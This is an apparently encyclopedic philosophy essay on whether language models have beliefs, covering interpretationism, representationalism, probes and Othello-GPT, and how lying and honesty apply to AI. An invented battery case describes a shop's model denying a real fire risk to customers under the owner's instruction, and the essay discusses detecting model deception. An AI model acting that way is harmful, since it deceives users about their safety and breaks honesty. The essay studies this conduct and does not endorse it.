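# Do Language Models Have Beliefs?

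## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and users readily describe them as they would describe a person, saying, for example, that the chatbot knows the capital of Peru or believes that the meeting is on Tuesday. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true. In their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) find positions ranging from the view that such talk is a category error to the view that ordinary conversation with a chatbot already justifies it.

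The answer matters outside philosophy. People explain one another's behavior by beliefs and desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether this method applies to chatbots literally or only as an elaborate metaphor. They add that others may be able to harm a being with desires, and that much discussion of AI safety assumes systems with goals and some idea of how to reach them. Tests for lying also depend on the answer. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), MASK, an evaluation that researchers use to catch models in lies, assumes that a model has beliefs which a tester can elicit and compare with its statements. If models have no such beliefs, it is unclear what the test measures.

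### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large collection of simple numerical units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects another. A training process sets the weights automatically, and once training ends they normally stay the same across all conversations.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "The cat sat on the", a trained model gives "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a tiny one. The software then picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the end, and runs the longer sequence through the network again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several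 hundred of these rounds.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through many layers before the model produces probabilities. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from the others. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". The numbers for "it" start out the same in any sentence, but in the later layers they come to reflect that "it" refers to the class. Researchers call these temporary values activations. They exist only while the model processes a particular text, whereas weights last from one conversation to the next. Anyone who wants to find a belief inside a model has to say whether to look at the weights or the activations.

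Training has two main phases. In pretraining, developers run text through the network, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. At each point, the network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, this phase puts no direct pressure on the network to represent the truth, only to find plausible continuations. It produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. In posttraining, developers train the base model on sample exchanges, and then on ratings of its answers, so that it favours replies that raters find helpful, honest and harmless. Accuracy starts to matter in this phase because raters can mark down wrong answers. Many recent models also learn in this phase to write out intermediate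 steps before they answer.

A chatbot is more than its trained network. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, stresses the distinction between the bare model and the system that engineers build around it. In his example, the system puts a hidden passage before the user's question. The passage introduces a conversation between a human and a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives a couple of sample questions with answers, and the model then continues the script. Companies that build products on a model give it standing instructions in much the same way, as text that comes before the customer's first message. These instructions don't change the model's weights, but they do change its activations, because the model now has a different text to continue.

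The surrounding system can also give the model tools. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as for a web search or a calculation, the system carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. These systems can look things up, run programs and act over many steps, so the evidence about whether they have beliefs includes more than their answers to questions.

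### Belief, proposition, credence and probe

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude that people have whenever they take something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that there is a coffee mug on the desk, which we mostly believe without thinking about them. In this sense, the word does not imply doubt as it does in "I believe he's already left". Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in another encyclopedia's entry titled *Belief*, add that beliefs are commonly thought to be unified by their role in producing action. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. All sides can accept this much, but they disagree about what more a belief requires.

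What a person believes is a proposition, the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The distinction between a proposition and its wording is harder to ignore with language models than with people, because models process text. If a model affirms a proposition in one phrasing and denies it in another, anyone who says it has a belief about that proposition needs to explain why its answers differ.

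Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are written as numbers from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). One standard approach ties credences to betting. Suppose someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Her credence that it is open is 3/4, and she should pay at most $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is open and nothing otherwise. A language model also computes numbers between 0 and 1, but they are probabilities of tokens. The probability it gives to "yes" as the next token is not, on its face, a degree of confidence in any proposition.

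A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information off a model's activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammar. Researchers run sentences with singular and plural subjects through a model and record the activations at one layer. They train the classifier to tell from these activations alone whether the subject is singular or plural, then test it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers remove the information about number from the activations and check whether the model starts to get verb agreement wrong. Probes are relevant to the dispute about belief because researchers have tried to train them to detect whether a model "takes" a statement to be true.

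### What belief is not

Whether a system has beliefs is a separate question from whether it is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that system. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France, even when she isn't thinking about Paris. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine belief and desire without first settling the question of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, however, Declan Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or be disposed to. On that account, a system incapable of feeling could not have beliefs.

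Intelligence is also distinct from belief, at least if the word means skill at hard tasks. Leading models match or beat people on examinations in graduate-level science and in several professions, but this alone does not show whether they hold the answers to be true. Most people are happy to say that a dog believes its owner is at the door, though a dog could not pass any of these examinations.

The question about meaning is whether a model's sentences mean anything, or whether readers merely project meaning onto strings that resemble human writing. An encyclopedia's sentences have meaning even though the encyclopedia itself has no beliefs. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have proposed that a model's outputs similarly get their meaning from the human text it was trained on. But meaning is not entirely separate from belief. Models can introduce names for new things, such as the parts of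 a picture they have just drawn in keyboard characters, and this seems to require an intention to refer. As Millière and Buckner report, Lederman and Mahowald respond by allowing that models may have attitudes after all.

### Honesty, truthfulness and lying

*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems assert, defines an honest AI system as one that "avoids asserting anything it does not believe". A truthful system is one that, for the most part, avoids stating falsehoods. So honesty is a matter of saying what one believes, and truthfulness a matter of saying what is true. (Philosophers who write about lying often use "truthful" for the former, which can confuse.)

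Whether a statement is honest doesn't depend on whether it is true, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) show. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes it but is wrong, so his statement is honest and false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, captors ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. He sends them to the cemetery, convinced that the man is somewhere else. By bad luck the comrade is there, so the prisoner's statement is true, but it is still a lie.

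We can check whether a speaker is truthful by comparing what they say with the world, but to check whether they are honest we need to know what they believe. If a speaker has no beliefs, we cannot make that check. *Truthful AI* defines an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes, so a system without beliefs could be honest only by asserting nothing.

Lying seems to need belief in the same way. Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum*, quotes a version of the traditional analysis from the philosopher Don Fallis. A speaker lies to a hearer if and only if

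1. the speaker says that p to the hearer,
2. the speaker believes that p is false, and
3. the speaker intends the hearer to believe that p because the speaker has said it.

The second condition separates Sartre's prisoner from George. A false statement is not always a lie, since people say false things in jokes, fiction and role play, and by mistake, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out to researchers who hope to detect deception inside models. People can also deceive without lying. For example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, and she replies that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but it misleads him, because she went out with her ex last night.

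Philosophers dispute the third condition. Thomas Carson describes a student who tells the dean that he did not cheat. The student knows that the dean will not believe him and doesn't care, because the dean punishes only those who confess. Another of Carson's examples is a witness who, under threat of death, gives false testimony that nobody in court will accept. Carson holds that both are lying, although neither means to deceive anyone. Some opponents reply that both do intend to deceive. Others reply that a statement made under threat of death is not a real assertion. The dispute matters for AI because showing that a model intends something can be harder than showing that it said something false.

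Researchers who study models have not settled on one definition either. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps both mental conditions, so a model deceives only if it deliberately tries to create or maintain a belief that it "itself considers false". *Truthful AI* drops both and defines a lie as a false statement, selected strategically for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort spent on making it true. A tester can apply this definition without first deciding whether the system believes anything, but it departs somewhat from the ordinary concept of lying. Sartre's prisoner, for example, did not lie by this definition, because what he said was true.

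### The battery case

In this invented example, a shop sells a rechargeable battery that can catch fire. Its customer assistant runs on a language model, which the owner instructs at the start of every conversation to tell customers that the battery cannot catch fire.

Someone unconnected to the shop asks the same model, in a neutral conversation without the shop's instruction, whether this battery can catch fire. The model says it can. Under the shop's instruction, the model writes a storage guide that tells readers to keep the battery away from heat. Under the same instruction, when a customer asks whether the battery can catch fire, the model says it cannot.

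Does the model believe that the battery can catch fire? And did it lie to the customer?

The weights are the same in both conversations, so whatever training stored about batteries is present in the shop as well as in the neutral conversation. The storage guide is consistent with the model still treating the battery as a fire risk while denying this to the customer. But the guide is weaker evidence than it looks, because heat also shortens a battery's life, and a writer who was sure that the battery could not burn might give the same advice. The instruction may instead have changed what the model believes for the length of the conversation, or the model may have been playing the part of a shop assistant. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats both possibilities as standing obstacles to ascribing beliefs to models, because a change of context easily modifies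 the beliefs and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

The model seems to meet the first of Fallis's three conditions, since it told the customer that the battery cannot catch fire. Whether it meets the second depends on what, if anything, it believes. The third requires an intention that she believe the claim, and the owner may be the only one who has that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying notes that a person can lie to someone through an intermediary that is not a person, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. So if the owner knows that the battery can burn and wants customers to think otherwise, the owner is lying to them through the model, whether or not the model is lying too.

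There are four competing views on how to settle whether language models have beliefs. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if and only if treating it as having them explains its behaviour well. Representationalists take a belief to be an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and perhaps feel as if it were true. Skeptics maintain that language models have no beliefs, or that nobody should use the word "belief" for them without heavy qualification.

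## Belief as what best explains behaviour: the interpretationist view

People predict each other fairly well by asking what the other person thinks and wants, without seeing inside one another's heads. Interpretationists hold that if ascribing a belief to someone explains her behaviour well enough, she has that belief, and that nothing more is required. They apply the same test to a dog or a chatbot.

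### Dennett and Davidson

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics, as when we predict that a dropped stone will fall. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its maker built it to do. We can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes Dennett's instructions for doing this. We work out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

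A player who assumes that a chess computer wants to win, and notices that she has left her queen undefended, can predict with some confidence that it will take the queen. She could not predict this from the electricity in its circuits, and hardly anyone could predict it from its program. Dennett thought that a system is a believer in the full sense of the word if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

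Donald Davidson came to a similar view by thinking about translation. He considered an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary. The speaker utters a sentence whenever it rains. To conclude that the sentence means "it is raining", the interpreter has to assume that the speaker has noticed the rain. But the interpreter's best guide to what the speaker believes is what her sentences mean. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, and then to look for the meanings and beliefs that best fit everything she says and does. He accepted that more than one set may fit equally well, and held that in such cases no further fact makes one set the right one.

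### Why beliefs come with desires

Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together, because neither alone is enough to predict what someone will do. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or he may expect rain and not mind getting wet. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Roughly, someone desires that P when she tends to do what would make P true if her beliefs were correct. She believes that P when she tends to do what would get her what she desires if P and her other beliefs were correct.

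Each definition uses the other, so no single act settles what someone believes, but further acts narrow the options. If the man also moves his papers into a waterproof bag, we have reason to think that he expects rain and cares more about the papers than about his coat.

### What makes an explanation good

The view needs a standard for what counts as a good explanation of behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use three tests in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* An explanation is accurate if its predictions mostly come true, powerful if it gives predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and tractable if the predictions are easy to work out.

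Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is easy but has no predictive power, since we can tell when the apple wants to fall only by watching it fall. When a woman buys a coffee because she wants one, however, we can predict that she will not want more after several cups and that she may well want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

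An interpreter can also be wrong. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, gave stock replies to patterns in what the user typed. Lederman and Mahowald imagine it fooling someone for an hour. That person may be sure that ELIZA has beliefs, but it has none, because describing it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes.

What a system is made of does not in itself matter to whether it has beliefs. Ancient people correctly ascribed beliefs to one another while holding wildly mistaken views about the body, and an alien with nothing like a brain could presumably have beliefs too. But facts about a system's internals can still affect which explanation of its behaviour is best. Learning that ELIZA works from a table of replies, for example, gives us a rival explanation of its behaviour. Some interpretationists also count such facts directly as data. Thormann (2026) reports in *Defining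 Strategic Deception* that the philosopher David Chalmers separates behavioural interpretationism, which counts only behaviour as data, from physical interpretationism, which also counts physical facts about the system.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025). On their definition, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. A model could therefore meet this definition for some beliefs and not for others. The definition allows for some wrong predictions but doesn't specify how many.

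### Libraries and new names

Anyone who denies that language models have beliefs needs another explanation of the models' behaviour. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that they are a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. The writer Ted Chiang compares prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what comes next. In Lederman and Mahowald's version of this position, which they call "bibliotechnism", models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

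On this view, a model's sentences can have only the meaning they inherit from human writers. Similarly, a photocopied page that gives Shakespeare's birth year is about Shakespeare because its author was writing about him, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. Models mostly produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences can inherit meaning too. They imagine a simple program that swaps names in existing sentences and prints "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it has a meaning because its words and structure come from meaningful text. If the wind blew the same words into the sand, they would mean nothing. A language model is more like the program than the wind, since training on intelligible text makes it produce intelligible text, and training on gibberish would make it produce gibberish.

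New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts under the new name. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had used it for Robespierre before, the model cannot have inherited that reference from its training text. A model that names the parts of its own drawing is an even stronger case, because the drawing did not exist until the model made it.

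Could the reference come from some other human being? Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The raters in posttraining.** Their feedback might tie the model's words to human purposes. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could manage the task about as well.
- **The engineers.** A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose that two teams build identical models, one as a chatbot and one only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything.
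- **The user.** Perhaps the user intends the new name, whatever it is, to refer to the person that the text describes. But a random generator could produce the same prompt by chance, and the reply would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising. Their objection is a frog that has evolved to croak, only on nights before rain, a sound very like "rain". Listeners could learn tomorrow's weather from the frog, but its croak is not a word.

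The puzzle is solved if the model has intentions. According to a standard theory, which goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a speaker introduces a name by intending to use it for a certain thing. If the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, the name refers to him just as a nickname made up by a person would. An interpretationist can ascribe this intention to the model without finding it in the network, because the intention explains why the facts in the reply all fit one man.

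Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. That evidence is only as strong as the impression that the new name refers to someone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but they think models cannot plausibly have them and conclude that the outputs have no literal meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a middle position, that a model's sentences can be true or false even though no chain of human speakers connects its names to their bearers. Its subtitle attributes this to design intention, and the case of the two teams is a difficulty for any such answer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the weaker view that most model text has meaning but the new names do not.

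Their more general argument does not rely on names. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like. It may reply that Lu does research, teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We could correctly explain this reply by the training data, the training objective and the resulting weights, but nobody could use that explanation to predict the model's next answer. We can predict a good deal by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such people. Methods for studying the inside of networks are improving, but Lederman and Mahowald expect the resulting explanations to remain as unwieldy as a neuroscientist's explanation of why someone bought a coffee.

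### The argument from answering questions

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) ascribe beliefs to models on the basis of their behaviour without relying on interpretationism. They start with observations that anyone can make, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when we ask it for the capital of France. They then argue that having such abilities implies having the rest of a mind. For example, someone who answers a question knows something, and someone who knows something believes it. They conclude that models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents. They add that their argument does not presuppose functionalism, the theory that a state is a mental state because of its causal role.

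The first step is the most obvious one to dispute. People say that a pocket calculator "answers" questions about multiplication, but most would call this a manner of speaking. Cappelen and Dever reply that people do not treat talk about ChatGPT's understanding as loose talk. Someone who says that she arrived at three o'clock will, if pressed, correct this to 2:57, but they argue that people who say ChatGPT understood their question do not take it back.

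Even if this is right about how people talk, it leaves open whether what they say is true. An interpretationist can explain how the chatbot differs from the calculator. Attributing a belief to the chatbot helps us predict what it will write in a letter, a summary or a piece of code, whereas saying that the calculator believes its result adds nothing once we know that it multiplies.

### Quasi-belief

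Chalmers adopts the interpretationist's method but leaves out the claim about what belief is. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes that p. The interpretation has to make sense of what the system does and help predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have a fairly large stock of quasi-beliefs, though on some subjects their answers are too inconsistent for them to have any.

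He leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. An interpretationist will say it is. A representationalist will want to look inside the model first, and someone who thinks belief requires feeling will also want evidence that the model feels. But all three can agree on what the model quasi-believes and use that to predict its behaviour.

DeVita thinks that the agreement gives up too much. He argues that explanations by quasi-belief are psychological in name only, and that someone content with them could miss whatever rich internal states models do have. One might also doubt that quasi-belief is a lesser form of belief. A person who rationalises a decision imitates reasoning, but rationalisation isn't a weak form of rationality. Chalmers deliberately keeps his term neutral on this point, so attributing quasi-beliefs to a model cannot settle questions that depend on real belief. If lying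 requires believing that one's statement is false, a model that only quasi-believes this has been shown to behave like a liar, but not to lie.

### The objection that belief becomes too cheap

We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, and so predict that it will turn on the heating. Does this mean the thermostat has beliefs?

Dennett was prepared to say that a thermostat has beliefs, though he counted it among the simplest and least interesting believers. He saw no sharp line between it and us. Lederman and Mahowald's tests allow a different answer because they let us compare explanations. The mechanical explanation of a thermostat's behaviour is as easy to use as the psychological one and at least as accurate, so ascribing beliefs to the thermostat adds nothing.

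DeVita applies the objection to more capable machines. On the interpretationist view, the chess computer Deep Blue would know how to play chess, and a robot vacuum cleaner would want to survey the flat for dust, which he thinks does not match what is going on inside it. He argues that when psychologists and philosophers use words such as "believe", they mostly mean states of minds and brains, and that applying them to software invites people to infer a psychology that isn't there.

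Part of this worry is about what listeners will infer. A commenter on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, points out that almost nobody who hears that a thermostat "wants" a warm room starts to credit it with long-term planning. The risk is greater with chatbots, since people confide in them and sometimes fall in love with them. But we can guard against confusion by being careful about what else we infer from saying that a chatbot has beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls for greater caution in attributing consciousness than in attributing knowledge, belief and desire, which are less demanding. Interpretationists would agree, and Lederman and Mahowald note that on many theories even fish and spiders have beliefs.

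DeVita proposes replacing "belief" and "desire" with the neutral terms "B-state" and "D-state". A B-state relates a question to the information a model has from training and to an output with a certainty between 0 and 1. In a D-state, the system ranks possible outputs relative to a goal. An interpretationist could reply that a certainty and a ranking together play much of the role that belief and desire play for Stalnaker, under new names.

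A deeper version of the objection is that how tractable an explanation is depends on who is using it. If a being with unlimited computing power could predict a chatbot from its weights alone, would the chatbot have no beliefs for that being? *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, another forum post, accepts that whether a system "is" an agent depends on the observer. Dennett resisted this, saying that beings who predicted us by physics alone would miss a real pattern, the one that makes many physically different events all count as, say, an order to buy shares. Whether beliefs can be real patterns yet visible only from a certain stance is one of the oldest disputes about his view.

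### The objection that models can't do enough

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the worry that, if belief is a matter of what someone does, language models give us little to interpret because they only produce text. They give two replies. First, some models can now do more. Google's PaLM-E, for example, joins a language model to a robot arm that can pick out a bag of crisps from the objects on a counter when asked. Second, writing is itself a rich way of acting. If a person could act only by sending and receiving text, we would not be tempted to say that she had no beliefs.

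Text also allows for strategic behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. An earlier ChatGPT model tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder. GPT-4 did not change its offers, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had already played the proposer.

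Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) also discuss coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Given a software task, such an agent divides it into smaller ones, writes code across several files, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail. It often writes out a plan and then follows it. We normally explain this sort of behaviour by a belief about the current state of the program, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out the plan.

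But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions, so the desires we ascribe to it depend on what the user has asked for. The agent starts each session without memory of earlier ones, so it does not build up lasting beliefs. And several sources shape its behaviour, including pretraining, later training, the operator's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority. They conclude that the question is open.

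The complication about goals seems the weakest of the three. An architect works to a client's brief, and we still explain her drawings by what she wants to achieve. Interpretationists ask whether a desire explains the behaviour, and it can do so wherever it came from. But the user's instruction changes how much the desire explains. If an agent's "desire" only repeats the instruction, we could often predict its conduct by reading the instruction. The belief explains more, since it accounts for why the agent edits one file and not another. The patchwork of influences is more serious, because it casts doubt on whether any one set of desires fits what the agent does.

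### The objection from unstable answers

Murray Shanahan and others have noted that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. If a model supports a plan under one wording of a question and opposes it under another, it is hard to explain both answers by one set of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein call this sensitivity to prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

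They suggest two replies. The first is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. The agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday has no interest in the poem you requested on Monday, but it wants to beat you, and this explains its moves. Many unstable "beliefs of the model" then become stable beliefs of different agents. (What such an agent is has become a topic of its own. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) discusses users who are convinced that a new being, "Aura", has emerged from their chats.) This reply does not help when answers vary within a single conversation.

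The other reply is that the model's answers could change while its beliefs stay fixed. Perhaps it has a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and varies its answers to achieve it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that unstable answers would then be evidence of lying.

This is ingenious, but an interpretationist has to use it with care. Since she ascribes beliefs and desires together, she can defend any belief ascription against conflicting answers by adding a desire to say something else. An explanation that fits every possible answer is no better than saying that an apple falls because it wishes to. The hypothesis that the model wants to please therefore has to predict when its answers will change. They should change when the user hints at what she hopes to hear, but not when we merely reorder the options. If they change just as much in both cases, the desire to please does not explain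 them.

A system can be somewhat inconsistent and still have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever warn against the "performance–existence fallacy" of inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue that a model that invents facts may still have beliefs. If a model claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, supposing that it believes this still helps us predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if a model gave radically inconsistent answers to every question, they say, interpretationists would deny that it has any beliefs. The most capable models are far more consistent than that. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that one inferred degree of belief predicts their answers to many differently framed prompts, though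 it works much less well for weaker models.

### The battery case

An interpretationist decides whether the shop's assistant believes that the battery can catch fire by looking for the best explanation of everything the assistant does. One possible explanation is that it believes the battery can catch fire and wants to follow the owner's instruction. This fits the neutral answer, the storage guide and the denial. Another is that the instruction has convinced it, for this conversation, that the battery is safe. This fits the denial and is compatible with the guide. The neutral answer is evidence against the second explanation only if the two conversations involve the same believer, or believers likely to agree because they share the same weights.

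To tell these explanations apart, we need behaviour that the owner's instruction doesn't cover. The instruction is about what to say to customers, so we could leave it in place and give the model tasks for the staff, such as listing the stockroom's hazards for an insurer or choosing a fire extinguisher for the shelf where the batteries are. If it lists the battery as a fire hazard and picks an extinguisher to match, the best explanation is that it believes the battery can burn. If it treats the battery as no more dangerous than a box of pencils, the instruction has probably changed its belief, and its answer to the customer was an honest mistake. If its answers change with every rewording, neither explanation works, and the interpretationist should not ascribe a belief on this point.

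Suppose the evidence favours the view that the model believes there is a fire risk. By the traditional definition, its answer is a lie only if it also intends the customer to believe it, and an interpretationist looks for that intention in behaviour too. If the customer mentions a news report about a fire, and the model gives her a reason to dismiss it and then a different reason when she doubts the first, the intention to convince her explains its behaviour, and it is lying. If it only repeats the required sentence and refers her to the safety leaflet when she presses, obedience to the owner is enough to explain its behaviour. Its answer would then not be a lie by the traditional definition, but it could still be one on Carson's view, which doesn't require an intention to deceive.

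## Belief as an internal state with the right role: the representationalist view

Representationalists think a belief is a state inside the believer that stands for what the belief is about. They treat sensible behaviour as evidence of such a state, but they don't think having a belief is the same as behaving sensibly. For example, a hypothetical machine that stored a reply for every conversation that could take place within an hour, and looked up the right one each time, would talk as sensibly as a person for that hour. Representationalists deny that it would have any beliefs, because nothing inside it would stand for the things it talked about.

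The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, leading defenders of this view, hold that to believe that p, a system needs an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role. Suppose a driver believes that the bridge is closed. A road sign caused a state in her head that represents the bridge as closed. Together with her belief that the tunnel is open and her desire to get home, that state makes her turn towards the tunnel. If she merely hoped that the bridge was closed, the state might represent the same proposition, but it would not make her turn.

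Researchers can seldom check whether an internal state plays the role of a belief in people, but they can do much of this checking in language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of eliciting belief work badly on a model. A person who bets on rain shows how likely she thinks rain is, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can record every activation in a model, change any of them, and rerun the same conversation from the same starting point. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether models have beliefs.

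### Othello-GPT and what it takes to represent something

A state must represent something to be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that language models meet all of them, at least to some degree. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in 2023.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs against one of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues gave the network only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without the rules or a description of the board. It still learned to give legal next moves a high probability. It could not have memorised the answers, because there are far too many possible games. Every game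 opens with one of four moves, so the team also trained a network only on games that began with three of them. It did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

One explanation is that the network keeps track of the board. The most relevant condition for representation is that a state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke does about fire. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p only if P(p | state) = 1, given suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state make p more likely. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations alone, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

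The strict definition raises a problem for any theory of belief, because a state that guarantees p can never be mistaken. Dretske answers that a state represents whatever it carried information about while the system was learning. After learning, the state can occur when p is false, and the system is then mistaken.

A probe can read the board accurately from a network's activations even if the network doesn't represent the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules in its own training could reconstruct the board from that list. The network might also represent the board without using it. Fodor required a representation to have causal powers, and researchers can test for these by editing activations. To simplify, suppose that one number is 1 when square E4 holds a black disc, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it holds a white one. The researchers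 run the network on a game that puts a black disc on E4, change the number to −1 partway through the computation, and let the network finish. If the number plays no role, the predicted moves should stay the same. In Li's experiment, the predictions changed to moves that fit the edited board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

Fodor also thought that a mental representation must have effects that make sense given its content, much as a person's conclusions make sense given her beliefs. Othello-GPT is a weaker example of this. Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that it chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. For example, one rule might be that black can play A4 if A4 is empty, B4 is white and C4 is black. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that this may make the network's behaviour less psychological. But the finding concerns how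 the network uses the board. A narrow rule about B4 and C4 can work only if something in the network registers which discs are there, so the network can use a bag of rules and still have a model of the board.

Othello also resembles a grammar in that it allows some moves and not others, and a network could master it without any idea of physical causes. Evidence about reasoning in other networks is mixed. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained one on a form of addition. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had switched to a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle. But large models show a "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail when asked about B, whereas someone who believes that A is B can normally answer questions about either.

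Other theories require a representation to share the structure of what it represents, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. Language models do well by this standard. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a probe can recover the approximate location of cities and landmarks, and the dates of events, from the activations of the Llama-2 models, which learned only from text. But many things can have the same structure, so a match alone does not determine which of them a state represents.

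The last condition concerns history. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies. According to teleosemantic theories, this history of selection makes the state a representation of such objects. Training also keeps what works, though it adjusts weights to reduce error, whereas mutations are random. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is unimportant, since either process can give a state a job that it may do badly. It is less clear what job a language model's states get from training.

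### Why representing is not yet believing

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) notes that we can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. Even a state that does represent the world may not be a belief. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents herself as the head chef but doesn't believe she is.

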